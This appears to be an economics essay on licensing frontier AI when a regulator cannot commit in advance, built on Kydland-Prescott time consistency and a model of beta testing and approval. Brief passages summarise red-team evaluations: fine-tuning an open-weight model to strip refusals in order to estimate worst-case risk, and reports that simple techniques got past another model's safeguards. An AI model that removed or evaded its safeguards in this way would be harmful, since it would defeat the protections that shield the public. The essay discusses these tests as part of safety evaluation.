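# Testing and approving AI systems when a regulator cannot bind itself in advance

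## Approval, external harm and promises that are hard to keep

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a public authority has judged the evidence about it. Many countries regulate new medicines this way, and proposals such as *Certified Safe* (2024) would extend the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The authority can demand tests and refuse a licence. How well these powers work depends partly on whether the regulator has commitment, the ability to bind itself now to an action it may later want to avoid.

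Suppose a regulator believes that a certain kind of AI system is too different from anything already in use. The benefits could be large, but the harm is hard to predict, and the regulator would prefer companies to build something more modest. It announces that it will not license the more ambitious kind, whatever the tests show. A company spends $2 billion building one anyway and submits it for approval. The test results are acceptable because, although some risk remains, the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm.

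Refusing the licence now would waste a useful system without recovering the $2 billion, which is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. The company has already taken the gamble the regulator wanted to prevent, and it turned out well. A regulator that cares about public welfare will want to grant the licence, and the company could have predicted this before it started building the system.

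### Why developers release too readily

The regulator's reason to intervene is external harm, the damage that use of a system does to people other than its user. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives political polarization, fraud, false information and threats to financial stability as examples. When customers expect a product to harm them, they will pay less for it or not buy it, so the developer loses revenue. People outside the sale can't put this pressure on the developer.

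Suppose users will pay $100 million in total for a finished system, and its use is equally likely to cause other people no damage or $280 million of damage. The expected damage is $140 million, so releasing the system without testing it first creates an expected net loss to society of $40 million. The developer still releases it because it collects $100 million either way.

The developer also has no reason to test the system before releasing it. Suppose a $5 million test would reveal which of the two cases holds. Half the time it would clear the system for release, for a gain to society of $100 million, and half the time it would prevent a disaster. Society's expected gain after paying for the test is $45 million. The developer would release the system in either case, so it would be spending $5 million on information it had no use for.

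*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that earns the same profit whether its product turns out good or bad for society. Without regulation, the firm introduces the product immediately and never withdraws it. The assumption about profit is extreme, because real developers have reputations to protect and live in the society they affect. But a developer that bears a tenth of the damage still ignores the rest.

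### What approval adds to liability

The ordinary legal remedy for harm to others is liability, under which the victims sue and the company pays. A company that expected to pay for all the damage it caused would take all of it into account, and licensing would be unnecessary. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations that determine when liability works better than direct regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm in full, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

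Two limits of liability look troublesome for AI. First, a company with $150 million in assets cannot pay $280 million in damages, even if a court finds it liable. Lawyers call such a party "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applied the term to firms as well as individuals. Second, when the harm is a slightly more polarized electorate, it is hard to say who would sue or what they could prove.

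Approval takes place before wide release and does not depend on the company's wealth or on a victim coming forward. It can also force a company to produce evidence it did not want to pay for. Its weakness is the regulator's limited knowledge. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) weighed this limitation against liability's weakened incentives and concluded that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone.

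Regimes differ widely in how much they rely on testing before approval and how much on damages after launch. Henry and colleagues contrast new drugs, which take an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, with the Boeing 737 MAX, which aviation authorities cleared after less than two years of tests. In their reading, aviation relies more on the threat of large damages after launch.

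The regulator decides on the licence after the company has decided what to build. Unless the regulator also controls the design, it can influence what the company builds only through what the company expects it to do later.

### The flood plain

The standard account of this difficulty comes from macroeconomics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is mainly about inflation and taxes, but it begins with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, so the government says it will not provide dams and levees. People build anyway. The dams and levees are then worth their cost, so the army engineers build them.

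Suppose the houses cost 20 to build and are worth 30 to the people who will live in them. Levees cost taxpayers 15. Without levees, the residents can expect flood damage of 25.

| Outcome | Residents | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses with levees | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Houses without levees | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Game theorists predict the outcome by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and reasoning backwards. The government decides last. Once the houses stand, the 20 spent on construction is sunk and no longer affects the choice. Houses are then worth 30 − 15 = 15 with levees and 30 − 25 = 5 without them, so the government builds the levees. People deciding whether to build houses expect this, so they compare a gain of 10, with levees at public expense, against 0 for staying away. They build, and society ends up at −5 when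 it could have had 0.

If they had believed the government's threat, they would have compared −15 with 0 and stayed away, and the government would never have had to carry it out. But the public can find reason to doubt the threat just by looking at what policymakers did after earlier floods, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out.

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator still wants to carry it out at every later date, whatever has happened by then. "No levees, even if you build" is not time-consistent, but "levees if you build" is, even though the government would rather people did not believe it. The same distinction applies to a regulator's announcements about AI. Companies can believe a warning that the regulator will refuse systems whose tests show more harm than benefit, because it will want to refuse such a system when one arrives. They have much less reason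 to believe that it will refuse a system that passes its tests.

Kydland and Prescott's example assumes that no law forbids building on the flood plain. An enforceable ban would solve the problem because it directly controls the first decision, whether to build. The equivalent for AI would be control over what companies develop, which a power to license finished systems does not provide.

Their general argument needs only two periods. Social welfare is S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where x stands for private decisions and π for policy. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect in the second period as well as the current one: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period comes, x₁ has already happened. A government without commitment therefore chooses π₂ so that

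∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would add another term to the left-hand side before setting the sum to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The first factor measures how far people's early decision responds to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much that decision matters for welfare, both directly and through its later effects. If either is zero, the two governments choose the same policy and commitment has no value. In AI licensing, x₁ could be the design of a system and π₂ the rule for licensing it. If a company would build the same system whatever it expected from the regulator, the regulator would gain nothing by committing to a rule in advance.

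Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states the two conditions, that expectations about policy must shape private choices and that those choices must affect other people. The flood plain example shows why the second condition is necessary. If the residents had to pay for their own levees, building there would bring them 10 − 15 = −5, so they would stay away without any threat.

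In Chari (1988), *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, a government with commitment sets its policy before private decisions are made. Without commitment, it sets policy afterwards and follows a sequential policy, making the best decision at each stage given what it then knows.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) find a similar conflict in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, which models the regulation of new technologies and includes AI among its examples. A firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. Limits on fines, on bans without proof of harm and on the regulator's research budget are fixed in advance. The authors look for limits that lead the regulator to act efficiently at that late stage.

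They find such limits, and under them the firm does not investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will leave an unexamined product on sale, so proof of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban an unexamined product, but the fine on an examined one takes the entire profit, so the firm again gains nothing by investigating. With only these instruments, getting the firm to investigate means accepting worse decisions from the regulator later.

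### New evidence, new governments and weak wills

Most of the reasons regulators reverse themselves have nothing to do with time consistency. An agency that approves a drug in March and withdraws it in June, after reports of heart failure, may be following its original plan exactly. Kydland and Prescott note that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a policy can specify a different action for each thing the government might observe. "License the system if the tests show more benefit than harm" is such a policy. In the opening case, the regulator knew that the tests might come back acceptable and said it would refuse even then, so it came to regret its promise without being surprised by the results.

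A change of government is also a separate problem. Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) distinguishes a government's need for credible commitment from political uncertainty, the fear that a coalition with different preferences will take over and undo its decisions. A new minister who is keener on AI might license a system that the last one would have refused. Kydland and Prescott exclude such disagreement by assuming that the government has one agreed objective that never changes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, stresses that the commitment problem they describe does not come from a conflict of aims between government and citizens.

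Time inconsistency does not necessarily explain most bad policy. Stokey suspects that many of the biggest blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. Licensing a dangerous system because of lobbying, for example, is a more familiar kind of failure than time inconsistency.

Weakness of will is a closer parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes series of choices that serve a person badly even though each choice seems to serve them well on its own. Someone who resolves in the morning not to drink and pours a glass in the evening has broken a plan, much as the government does when it builds the levees. Chari traces the economic study of such reversals to Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s analysed a person whose tastes change over time. Strotz showed that a person whose tastes stay the same has no reason to abandon the original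 plan.

The government on the flood plain has constant tastes and weighs all the future consequences of the levees. It still abandons its plan, because somebody else acts between the plan and the final decision. Kydland and Prescott wanted to limit policymakers' discretion, but wrote that the reason was "not that they are stupid or evil". Trying harder would not help a regulator in this position, because granting the licence is the better choice at the moment of decision.

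### First-best and second-best

Economists use as their yardstick an imaginary planner who controls design, testing and release, and so has nobody to deter. The first-best is the outcome this planner would choose, counting everyone's gains and losses. In the flood plain example, it is the empty plain, worth 0. The second-best is the best outcome available under a further constraint, here the inability to commit in advance. In the example, it is the plain with houses and levees, worth −5. Leaving the houses exposed would be worth −15, so a government that has failed to deter the builders is right to protect the houses.

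Whether AI regulation faces a loss of this kind depends on how developers choose what to build. Joao Guerreiro of UCLA and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Sergio Rebelo of Northwestern University and Pedro Teles of the Banco de Portugal and Católica-Lisbon built the model that addresses this question most directly. In their working paper (2023), which they have revised several times, they ask how a regulator should test and license AI when nobody knows the external harm in advance and developers may be more optimistic about it than the rest of society. In the September 2024 version, the developer also chooses the innovation level, meaning how far a new system departs from existing ones, while the May 2026 version takes the system as given.

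## When to test, release or refuse a system that already exists

Once a developer has finished an AI system and applied for a licence, the regulator can let the system go on sale at once, demand a test first, or refuse. The development cost is sunk, so the regulator only has to compare future benefits with future harms. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues derive two rules for making the best choice.

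### The model

The model has N households, one developer and two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. In each period, households can buy a licence to use the system at a price p. Using it is worth u to a household, and everyone knows u in advance. (In this version u rises with the innovation level, but that level is fixed once the system exists.)

Nobody knows in advance how much harm a system will do. Internal harm falls on the user, for example when a system manipulates people into bad decisions. External harm falls on everybody, including households that never bought a licence. For each kind, φ measures how far the system's effects depart from what people want (φᵢ for internal effects, φₑ for external). The harm is φ², so a departure in either direction is bad. Before anyone has used the system, the expected value of φ is zero, so the expected harm, σ² = E(φ²), is also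 the variance of φ. In this model, more uncertainty about a system therefore always means more expected harm.

External harm grows with the number of users, µ. Each household suffers φₑ²µ, so σₑ² is the expected harm from one user to one person. The developer suffers this harm as a household does.

In period one, the regulator chooses the number of users, µ₁. It can open sales to all N households or allow only a beta test, a release to a limited group to learn about harm before a wider release. Either way, people's use of the system provides evidence about its harm. This evidence is incomplete because short-run effects differ from long-run effects by a random amount, but it gives the regulator a new best estimate of φ, written φ̂, and a smaller variance, σ̂². Expected harm is now ψ = φ̂² + σ̂².

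In period two, the regulator uses this figure to choose µ₂, the number of long-run users. If it withdraws the system, the harm stops. The long run has weight β and the short run has weight 1 − β.

### When to approve

The second decision is the easier one to work out. One more user in period two gains u and expects internal harm of ψᵢ. The same user imposes expected harm of ψₑ on each of the N households and on the developer. The net gain to society is

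u − ψᵢ − (N + 1)ψₑ.

The price does not appear because it only moves money from the user to the developer. The expression is also the same for every user, so if one user is worth having, all of them are. The regulator should therefore approve the system for everyone if

ψₑ ≤ (u − ψᵢ)/(N + 1)

and withdraw it otherwise.

Without regulation, the developer charges each user the most they will pay, u − ψᵢ, and suffers only its own share of the harm, so it releases the system if ψₑ ≤ u − ψᵢ. Suppose there are 999 households and the system is worth 100 to each user after internal harm. The regulator's limit on ψₑ is then 0.1, and the developer's is 100. If each user does 0.5 of harm to each person, society loses 500 for every 100 it gains. The developer still sells, because it collects 100 from each user and suffers only 0.5 of harm per user.

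The "+1" counts the developer among the victims, and it is the only reason the developer ever holds back. It matters little to the regulator, because one more victim among millions barely changes the total. In their May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues replace N + 1 with N + χ, where χ is 1 if the developer suffers like everyone else and 0 if it does not suffer at all. If χ = 0, the developer will sell anything people will pay for.

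After testing and approval, a system is usually still expected to cause some external harm. The rule allows this remaining harm if the benefit is larger, so approval does not mean that the system is safe. The rule can also reject a system that looked fairly harmless in the test. If φ̂ is close to zero but the test provided little information, σ̂² is still large, and that alone can push ψₑ over the limit.

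Users who understand the internal harm pay u − ψᵢ, so the price already accounts for that harm and the regulator only has to estimate external harm. If users overlook the internal harm, perhaps because the system exploits their weak self-control, they pay the full u. This raises the developer's limit to u but leaves the regulator's limit unchanged, and the regulator then has to estimate both harms.

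### When to test first

In period one, the same calculation uses the expected harms from before the test. Each user adds

(1 − β)[u − σᵢ² − (N + 1)σₑ²]

to society's welfare in the short run. If the bracket is zero or more, the regulator should allow full release at once. Use pays for itself from the first day, and it produces evidence too, so holding the system back would gain nothing.

If the bracket is negative, every early user is a net loss, but the evidence is still useful, so the regulator should allow only as many users as it takes to produce it. In the September 2024 version, a test gives the same information however small it is. The best test therefore involves a vanishingly small group and causes almost no loss, so the regulator never refuses a system without testing it.

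Guerreiro and colleagues compare these choices with the developer's. The table's first row shows the limits from the example with 999 households.

| Expected external harm from one user to one person | Low (up to 0.1) | Middle (0.1 to 100) | High (over 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period one: developer | release | release | test |
| Period one: regulator | release | test | test |
| Period two: developer | release | release | withdraw |
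| Period two: regulator | release | withdraw | withdraw |

Regulation changes nothing for the least and most dangerous systems. The developer would test a very dangerous system anyway, because its own share of the harm would exceed the cost of testing. The developer and the regulator disagree only about the systems in between, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues say that a ban on high-risk systems alone would not be enough. This range is wide because the developer's limit is N + 1 times the regulator's. In a country with millions of households, it covers nearly everything between a harmless product and one its own maker would fear.

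Both rules are time-consistent, so the regulator can follow them without commitment and developers can believe them.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a system brings a benefit of 100 per user, and each user causes a total harm of either 40 or 220 across everyone affected. The two harm figures are equally likely, and there is no internal harm. Expected harm is 130 per user, so the expected net benefit is −30. The long run has a weight of 0.7, and one period of use reveals which harm figure is correct.

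| Policy | Short run (weight 0.3) | Long run (weight 0.7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all and never withdraw | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Refuse outright | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to all, withdraw if harm is high | −30 | +30 | 12 |
| Test on a few people, release if harm is low | 0 | +30 | 21 |

The +30 comes from having a choice. If harm turns out low, the regulator approves and society gains 60. If it turns out high, the regulator withdraws the system and society gets 0 where it would have lost 120. The average of 60 and 0 is 30. A regulator that had to decide without evidence could only choose between −30 and 0, and would take 0. In general, if n is the net benefit,

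E[max(n, 0)] ≥ max(E[n], 0).

On average, a regulator does at least as well by choosing the better action for each test result as by choosing one action for the average case. The test helps because the regulator can release the system after a good result and refuse it after a bad one. It doesn't make the system safer, and on average it doesn't change the expected harm from release, because the good and bad results balance out.

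The two sides are equal when no test result would change the decision. If the possible harms were 40 and 90, the regulator would approve the system either way. Immediate release would be worth 35 and testing first only 24.5, because the test would delay a useful product without changing the decision. Guerreiro and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some results lead to approval and others to withdrawal. A developer also gains from testing under a similar assumption, but only if some result would make the developer itself withdraw the system.

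The value of a test also depends on how far apart the possible harms are. If expected harm stays at 130 but the two cases are 10 and 250, the test is worth 31.5. If they are 100 and 160, it is worth nothing, because the system isn't worth releasing even in the good case. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI and has a similar result. Pilot projects become more valuable as uncertainty grows, but even a busy, expensive pilot has little value if the company learns nothing it can use later.

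Under the rule for period one, the regulator should sometimes release a system to everyone despite a 50% chance of having to withdraw it. Suppose the possible harms are 40 and 140. Expected harm is 90, slightly less than the benefit, so the regulator should release the system. Full release is worth 24, while running a small test first is worth 21. Release makes sense only because the regulator can withdraw the system and the harm then stops.

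### How large the test should be

Real tests on a handful of people often reveal nothing. The May 2026 version allows for this by giving a test on µ₁ users a probability q of producing information:

q = (µ₁/κ)^α if µ₁ is below κ, and q = 1 otherwise.

Here κ is the number of participants needed to be sure of learning something, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of participants. When α is close to 0, even a tiny test is almost always informative. When α is close to 1, a test with κ/2 participants has roughly a 50% chance of being informative.

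If the test is inconclusive, the regulator has learned nothing. It ordered the test only because expected harm was over the limit, and expected harm is still over the limit, so it should refuse the system. A developer with a system in the middle range would release it after the same result.

Choosing the size means weighing the harm from one more participant now against a slightly better chance of a good decision later. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise this in a benefit-cost ratio,

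Λ = [β/(1 − β)] × E[max(u − ψᵢ − (N + χ)ψₑ, 0)] / [σᵢ² + (N + χ)σₑ² − u].

The numerator is what society expects to gain per user from an informed decision. The denominator is the expected net loss from each participant in the test. In the main example both are 30, so Λ is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The best test size is

µ₁ = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), 1}.

Suppose there are a million households, κ is 10,000 and α is ½. The term in round brackets is about 117, far above 1, so the regulator should test on the full 10,000 and be certain of an answer. This lowers the value of testing per household only from 21 to 20.91. When a conclusive test needs only a small part of the population, using fewer participants is rarely worthwhile, because everyone else benefits from the answer.

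The answer changes for systems that are probably bad. A regulator can be right to run a test that may well reveal nothing, on a system that it will most likely reject. If the chance of low harm falls from 50% to 10% and a conclusive test needs 100,000 people, expected harm is 202 and Λ is only 0.14. The best test then has about 47,000 participants and a 31% chance of revealing nothing. It is worth 1.44 per household, compared with 1.14 for the conclusive test and 0 for refusing.

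When the regulator's best test is smaller than a conclusive one, as in this last example, a developer that tested at all would choose a larger test than the regulator would. The developer ignores most of the harm that participants do to others, and it may also be more optimistic about that harm. In the May 2026 version, the regulator therefore sets a maximum number of users. Mandatory testing here mainly stops companies from calling a wide release a test, though we usually think of it as forcing them to do more.

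Refusing a system without testing it becomes sensible when small tests are useless or expensive. The appendix to the September 2024 version considers α above 1, where a test with few participants has almost no chance of working. The regulator should then run the full test if Λ is at least κ/N and otherwise refuse without testing. In the pessimistic example, where Λ is 0.14, it should run the test if that requires 10% of the population and refuse the system if it requires 20%. Fixed costs have a similar effect. The May 2026 version leaves them out but notes that they would lead the regulator to refuse some systems without testing them. In the main example, a test with fixed costs above about 21 per household would not be worth running.

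The model assumes that external harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. This is reasonable for political polarization, but much less so for a system that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because one participant might be enough to cause the harm. A regulator could admit only people it trusts, but then it would learn little about what malicious users would do. Red-teaming, in which hired experts play the attackers, partly solves this problem. The March 2025 version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues counts red-teaming as a form of beta testing, although its formulas still describe a release to ordinary users.

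The other difference is that a limited release can reduce harm as well as measure it. Guerreiro and colleagues present Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, as the kind of beta test their model predicts. Anthropic researchers describe a somewhat different purpose in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reporting that the project let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Suppose that, in the main example, such repairs lowered the high harm from 220 to 90 during the test. The regulator could then approve the system in either case, and the test period would be worth 24.5 instead of 21, even if nobody learned anything from it.

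### Releases that cannot be undone

A regulator cannot withdraw some AI systems after their release. The clearest case is a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how it behaves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can keep a model's weights closed and release them later, but cannot take them back once they are public. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer keeps some control until the weights become public. After that, people can copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer knowing.

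The May 2026 version covers irreversible release in one paragraph, which sets β to 0, as if there were no second period. The regulator should then allow systems whose expected benefit is at least as large as their expected harm and forbid all others. In the main example, this means refusing a system that could have been worth 21 if tested.

Setting β to 0 is right if release is the only way to learn, because the regulator then has no later decision in which to use the information. But a developer can test a model while keeping the weights on its own computers, and the regulator can wait for the results before it allows publication. The value of 21 in the example comes from deciding after the test, which a contained test still allows even if release can't be reversed. If release is irreversible, the plan to release the system to everyone and withdraw it if harm is high falls in value from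 12 to −30.

It also means that more systems need a test. Take again the system with possible harms of 40 and 140, which the regulator should release immediately if it can withdraw it later. If it can't, immediate release is worth only 10, while a contained test followed by release in the good case is still worth 21. For a contained test that costs nothing and reveals the harm fully, immediate irreversible release is better only if

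(1 − β)E[n] > βE[max(−n, 0)].

For this system, the left side (the short-run benefit of not waiting) is 3, and the right side (the expected long-run loss from being stuck with a harmful system) is 14. So a regulator that applied the ordinary rule for period one to open weights would approve too much. One that followed the β = 0 rule would wrongly release this system untested and wrongly refuse the one in the main example.

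Contained tests make mistakes too. Suppose a test always clears low-harm systems but also clears one in ten high-harm systems. In the main example, the test's value falls from 21 to 16.8. If it cleared more than half of the high-harm systems, a good result would no longer justify release, and the regulator would go back to refusing every system. There may be another chance to catch the error if a system stays on the company's servers, but not once its weights are published.

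A useful test of an open-weight model also has to examine what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The same ability can therefore be acceptable in a closed model but not in an open one, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open models. In the theoretical model, the limit on expected harm is the same for both, but an open system reaches it at a lower level of capability.

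OpenAI ran a test of this kind before publishing its gpt-oss model in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imitated an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model until it almost never refused a dangerous request, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model, which they did not release, scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall, and o3 was below the level the company classes as high risk. Compared with open models already available, the modified model added a little to what people could do in biology. These findings contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

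This looks a lot like the contained test in the example, except that OpenAI both ran the test and made the decision. It also measured abilities, so somebody still has to judge how much harm those abilities would cause. The comparison with existing open models is sensible, because refusing a licence does not prevent harm that people can already do with another model they can download. But if every release adds a little harm, the total can become large without any single release looking unacceptable, as Tse and colleagues warn.

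It is hard to estimate how often such tests miss something, which is a serious gap because the value of a contained test depends directly on its error rate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously the worst behaviour that realistic tampering could produce. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for years after publication, while a test can use only the methods available when it is run.

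The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Z.ai said that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, cite this release as an example of good practice. In their account, selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then other users got access through the company's servers, and the weights came last.

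A month later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai is not neutral about its own release either. If the figures are right, the two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards. The delay could still have been worthwhile as a test, but only if some result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. A regulator with the power to refuse a release can ensure that some test results would prevent it.

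Red-teaming can show that a model writes working attack code, but not what happens to an electorate when millions of people talk to the model every day. Letting people use the model through the company's servers, with the weights still private, also produces some of that evidence while the developer can still switch the model off. Two weeks of such use would be far too short to reveal harms that build up over years.

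## Why a threat to refuse approval is hard to keep

The rules for testing and approval apply once a system has been built, but someone must first decide what to build. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues have the developer decide by choosing an innovation level, ℓ. Existing systems have level 0. A higher level makes a system more useful, but each further step adds less. Uncertainty about harm and the cost of development, f(ℓ), both rise at an increasing rate as the level goes up.

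Let B(ℓ) be what a finished system of level ℓ is worth to society if the regulator follows the two rules. Before development starts, society's expected gain is

B(ℓ) − f(ℓ).

The first-best level, ℓ*, makes this gain as large as possible. Left alone, the developer has no reason to aim for it.

### A ban that would work if developers believed it

Guerreiro and colleagues describe a simple policy that reaches the first-best using only tests and licences. The regulator announces that it will refuse every system whose level is not ℓ*, including those below ℓ*. If a developer builds a system of level ℓ*, the regulator tests and approves it under the ordinary rules.

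A developer that believes this announcement expects to lose f(ℓ) if it builds any other level, so it will build ℓ* or nothing. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the developer's expected gain from ℓ* is larger than society's, because users pay it the full value of the system while other people bear nearly all the external harm. It will therefore build ℓ* if society stands to gain from that design. The regulator then tests and releases the system exactly as the planner would.

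Suppose a developer builds a system at some other level anyway. The development cost has already been spent. Refusing the system brings society 0, while following the ordinary rules brings B(ℓ). B(ℓ) can't be negative, because the ordinary rules allow the regulator to refuse, and it is positive whenever the system has some chance of deserving release. The regulator will therefore want to drop the ban, just as the government on the flood plain wants to build the levees.

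### Two designs

A developer can build one of two systems. All figures are in millions of dollars.

The modest design costs 15 to develop, is worth 40 to its users and causes 10 in harm to other people. The ambitious design costs 20 and is worth 100. It causes either 60 or 200 in harm, with equal probability, and a free test will show which. The developer captures all the value and bears none of the harm.

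If the test shows harm of 60, society gains 40 from releasing the ambitious system. If it shows harm of 200, society would lose 100, so the regulator refuses approval. A finished ambitious system is therefore worth ½ × 40 = 20 to society on average, which just equals its development cost. The developer earns 100 when the system is approved, which happens half the time, so its average profit is 50 − 20 = 30.

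| Outcome | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Modest system, approved | +25 | +15 |
| Ambitious system, tested, approved if harm is 60 | +30 | 0 |
| Ambitious system, refused without a test | −20 | −20 |

The regulator would like to announce a ban on the ambitious design. If the developer believed the ban would hold, it would build the modest system and gain 25 rather than lose 20 on the ambitious one, and society would gain 15. But once the ambitious system exists, the regulator can get 20 by testing it and 0 by refusing it. The developer therefore expects a test and builds the ambitious system, because its payoff is then 30 rather than 25, and society ends up with 0.

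Testing makes the ban even harder to keep. Breaking it is worth 20 on average before the test and 40 after a good result, when everyone can also see that the regulator would be turning away a system that passed.

The regulator can keep its other threat, to refuse a system that fails, without committing in advance, because releasing that system would lose 100. Without regulation, the developer would release the ambitious system untested and earn 80, while society would lose 50 on average. Refusing failed systems raises society's result from −50 to 0, and the ban would add another 15.

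### When refusal would be believable

The argument assumes that the whole development cost is sunk by the time the regulator decides. In practice, developers spend the money gradually. Suppose that a developer whose ambitious project is stopped, or fails its test, will go on to build the modest system. Stopping the project is then worth 15 to society. If the developer has already spent x, letting it finish is worth

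20 − (20 − x) + ½ × 15 = x + 7.5.

The regulator will therefore want to stop the project, and its threat to do so is believable, as long as the developer has spent less than 7.5 of the 20. Once the system is finished, testing it yields 27.5 and refusing it yields 15, so a threat to ban it isn't believable even with the chance of getting the modest system instead. An early threat works only if the regulator knows about the design in time and has the power to stop work on it.

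The system must also have some chance of passing. If the ambitious design did 110 of harm even in the good case, no test result would justify release, so the regulator would always want to refuse it and developers would believe the ban. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to all AI bans, because some proposals cover only systems whose risk the regulator considers unacceptable whatever the benefits.

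The objection doesn't help with systems that might turn out well, though. Let p be the chance that the ambitious system passes. The developer prefers it to the modest one if 100p − 20 is more than 25, so p must be above 45%. Society prefers it only if 40p − 20 is more than 15, so p must be above 87.5%. Below 45%, the developer would choose the modest design without any threat. Between 45% and 87.5%, the regulator needs a threat, but a finished system is worth at least 18 to test. So in this example the regulator needs the ban only for systems with a good enough chance of passing that it will want to test them.

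Another assumption is that the regulator cares only about present and future welfare. Real officials also care about blame. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models a regulator whose decisions other people will evaluate once they know how things turned out. This regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information.

A regulator that counts all harm at twice its real size may find the ban easy to keep. It will refuse the ambitious system even after a good test, because 100 − 120 is negative, but it will still approve the modest one, because 40 − 20 is positive. The developer therefore builds the modest system, and society gets its 15. But the same regulator would also refuse a system worth 100 with a known harm of 60, even if nobody had a better design. Officials can also be biased the other way. A regulator that wants the country's AI companies to succeed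 has an extra reason to license a system that has passed its tests.

### Reputation

The most important objection is that regulators decide more than once. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, assumes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can commit to a rule for approving drugs, and defends this by pointing to the large number of drugs it considers. If the FDA broke its commitment on one drug, companies developing later drugs could stop trusting it.

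The two-design example shows how strong this effect can be. Say the regulator faces a new developer with the same two designs every year, and values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. If it has always kept the ban, developers build modest systems and society gains 15 a year. If it ever breaks the ban, nobody believes it again and society gains 0 a year. The future loss from breaking it is

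15 × 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 285.

The immediate gain is 20, or 40 after a good test. The regulator should keep its promise, and developers can work that out. Even one such case every ten years would make the ban believable before testing.

This is a good reply to the simple argument, but it works better for drugs than for frontier AI. A drug agency reviews many products of roughly comparable importance. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and one system can be far more valuable than the others. A regulator with 285 to lose will still break the ban for a system whose stakes are more than about 14 times the usual level. Developers know this, so the ban is weakest for the largest projects.

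The calculation also leaves out the chance that a new government will start afresh. If that chance is one in ten each year, the future loss falls from 285 to about 88, and a system with five times the usual stakes is enough to make the regulator break the ban.

Repeated decisions can make a regulator's threat credible, but they don't guarantee it. Developers may start out believing that the regulator always gives in. If one refusal wouldn't change their minds, the regulator has no reason to refuse a useful system, so it approves the system and confirms their belief. To gain a reputation for toughness, a regulator may first have to refuse a valuable system in public. If the ban then deters everyone from building ambitious systems, later developers never see the regulator enforce it.

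### What developers and regulators know

In the example the developer is certain that the regulator will give in. A small doubt would change its decision. If it thinks there is a chance s that the regulator will enforce the ban, its expected profit from the ambitious system is

50(1 − s) − 20.

This falls to 25, the profit from the modest system, when s is 10%. So a threat that developers mostly disbelieve can still work.

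The 10% figure is low because the two designs are almost equally profitable. Suppose the ambitious system were worth 200 to users and caused either 160 or 300 in harm. Society's figures would be the same as before, but the developer's average profit would be 80, and it would take a 55% chance of enforcement to deter it. Developers may also be too confident about passing the test, which makes the ambitious design more attractive to them. Vague threats are therefore most useful where the developer has little to gain from ignoring them.

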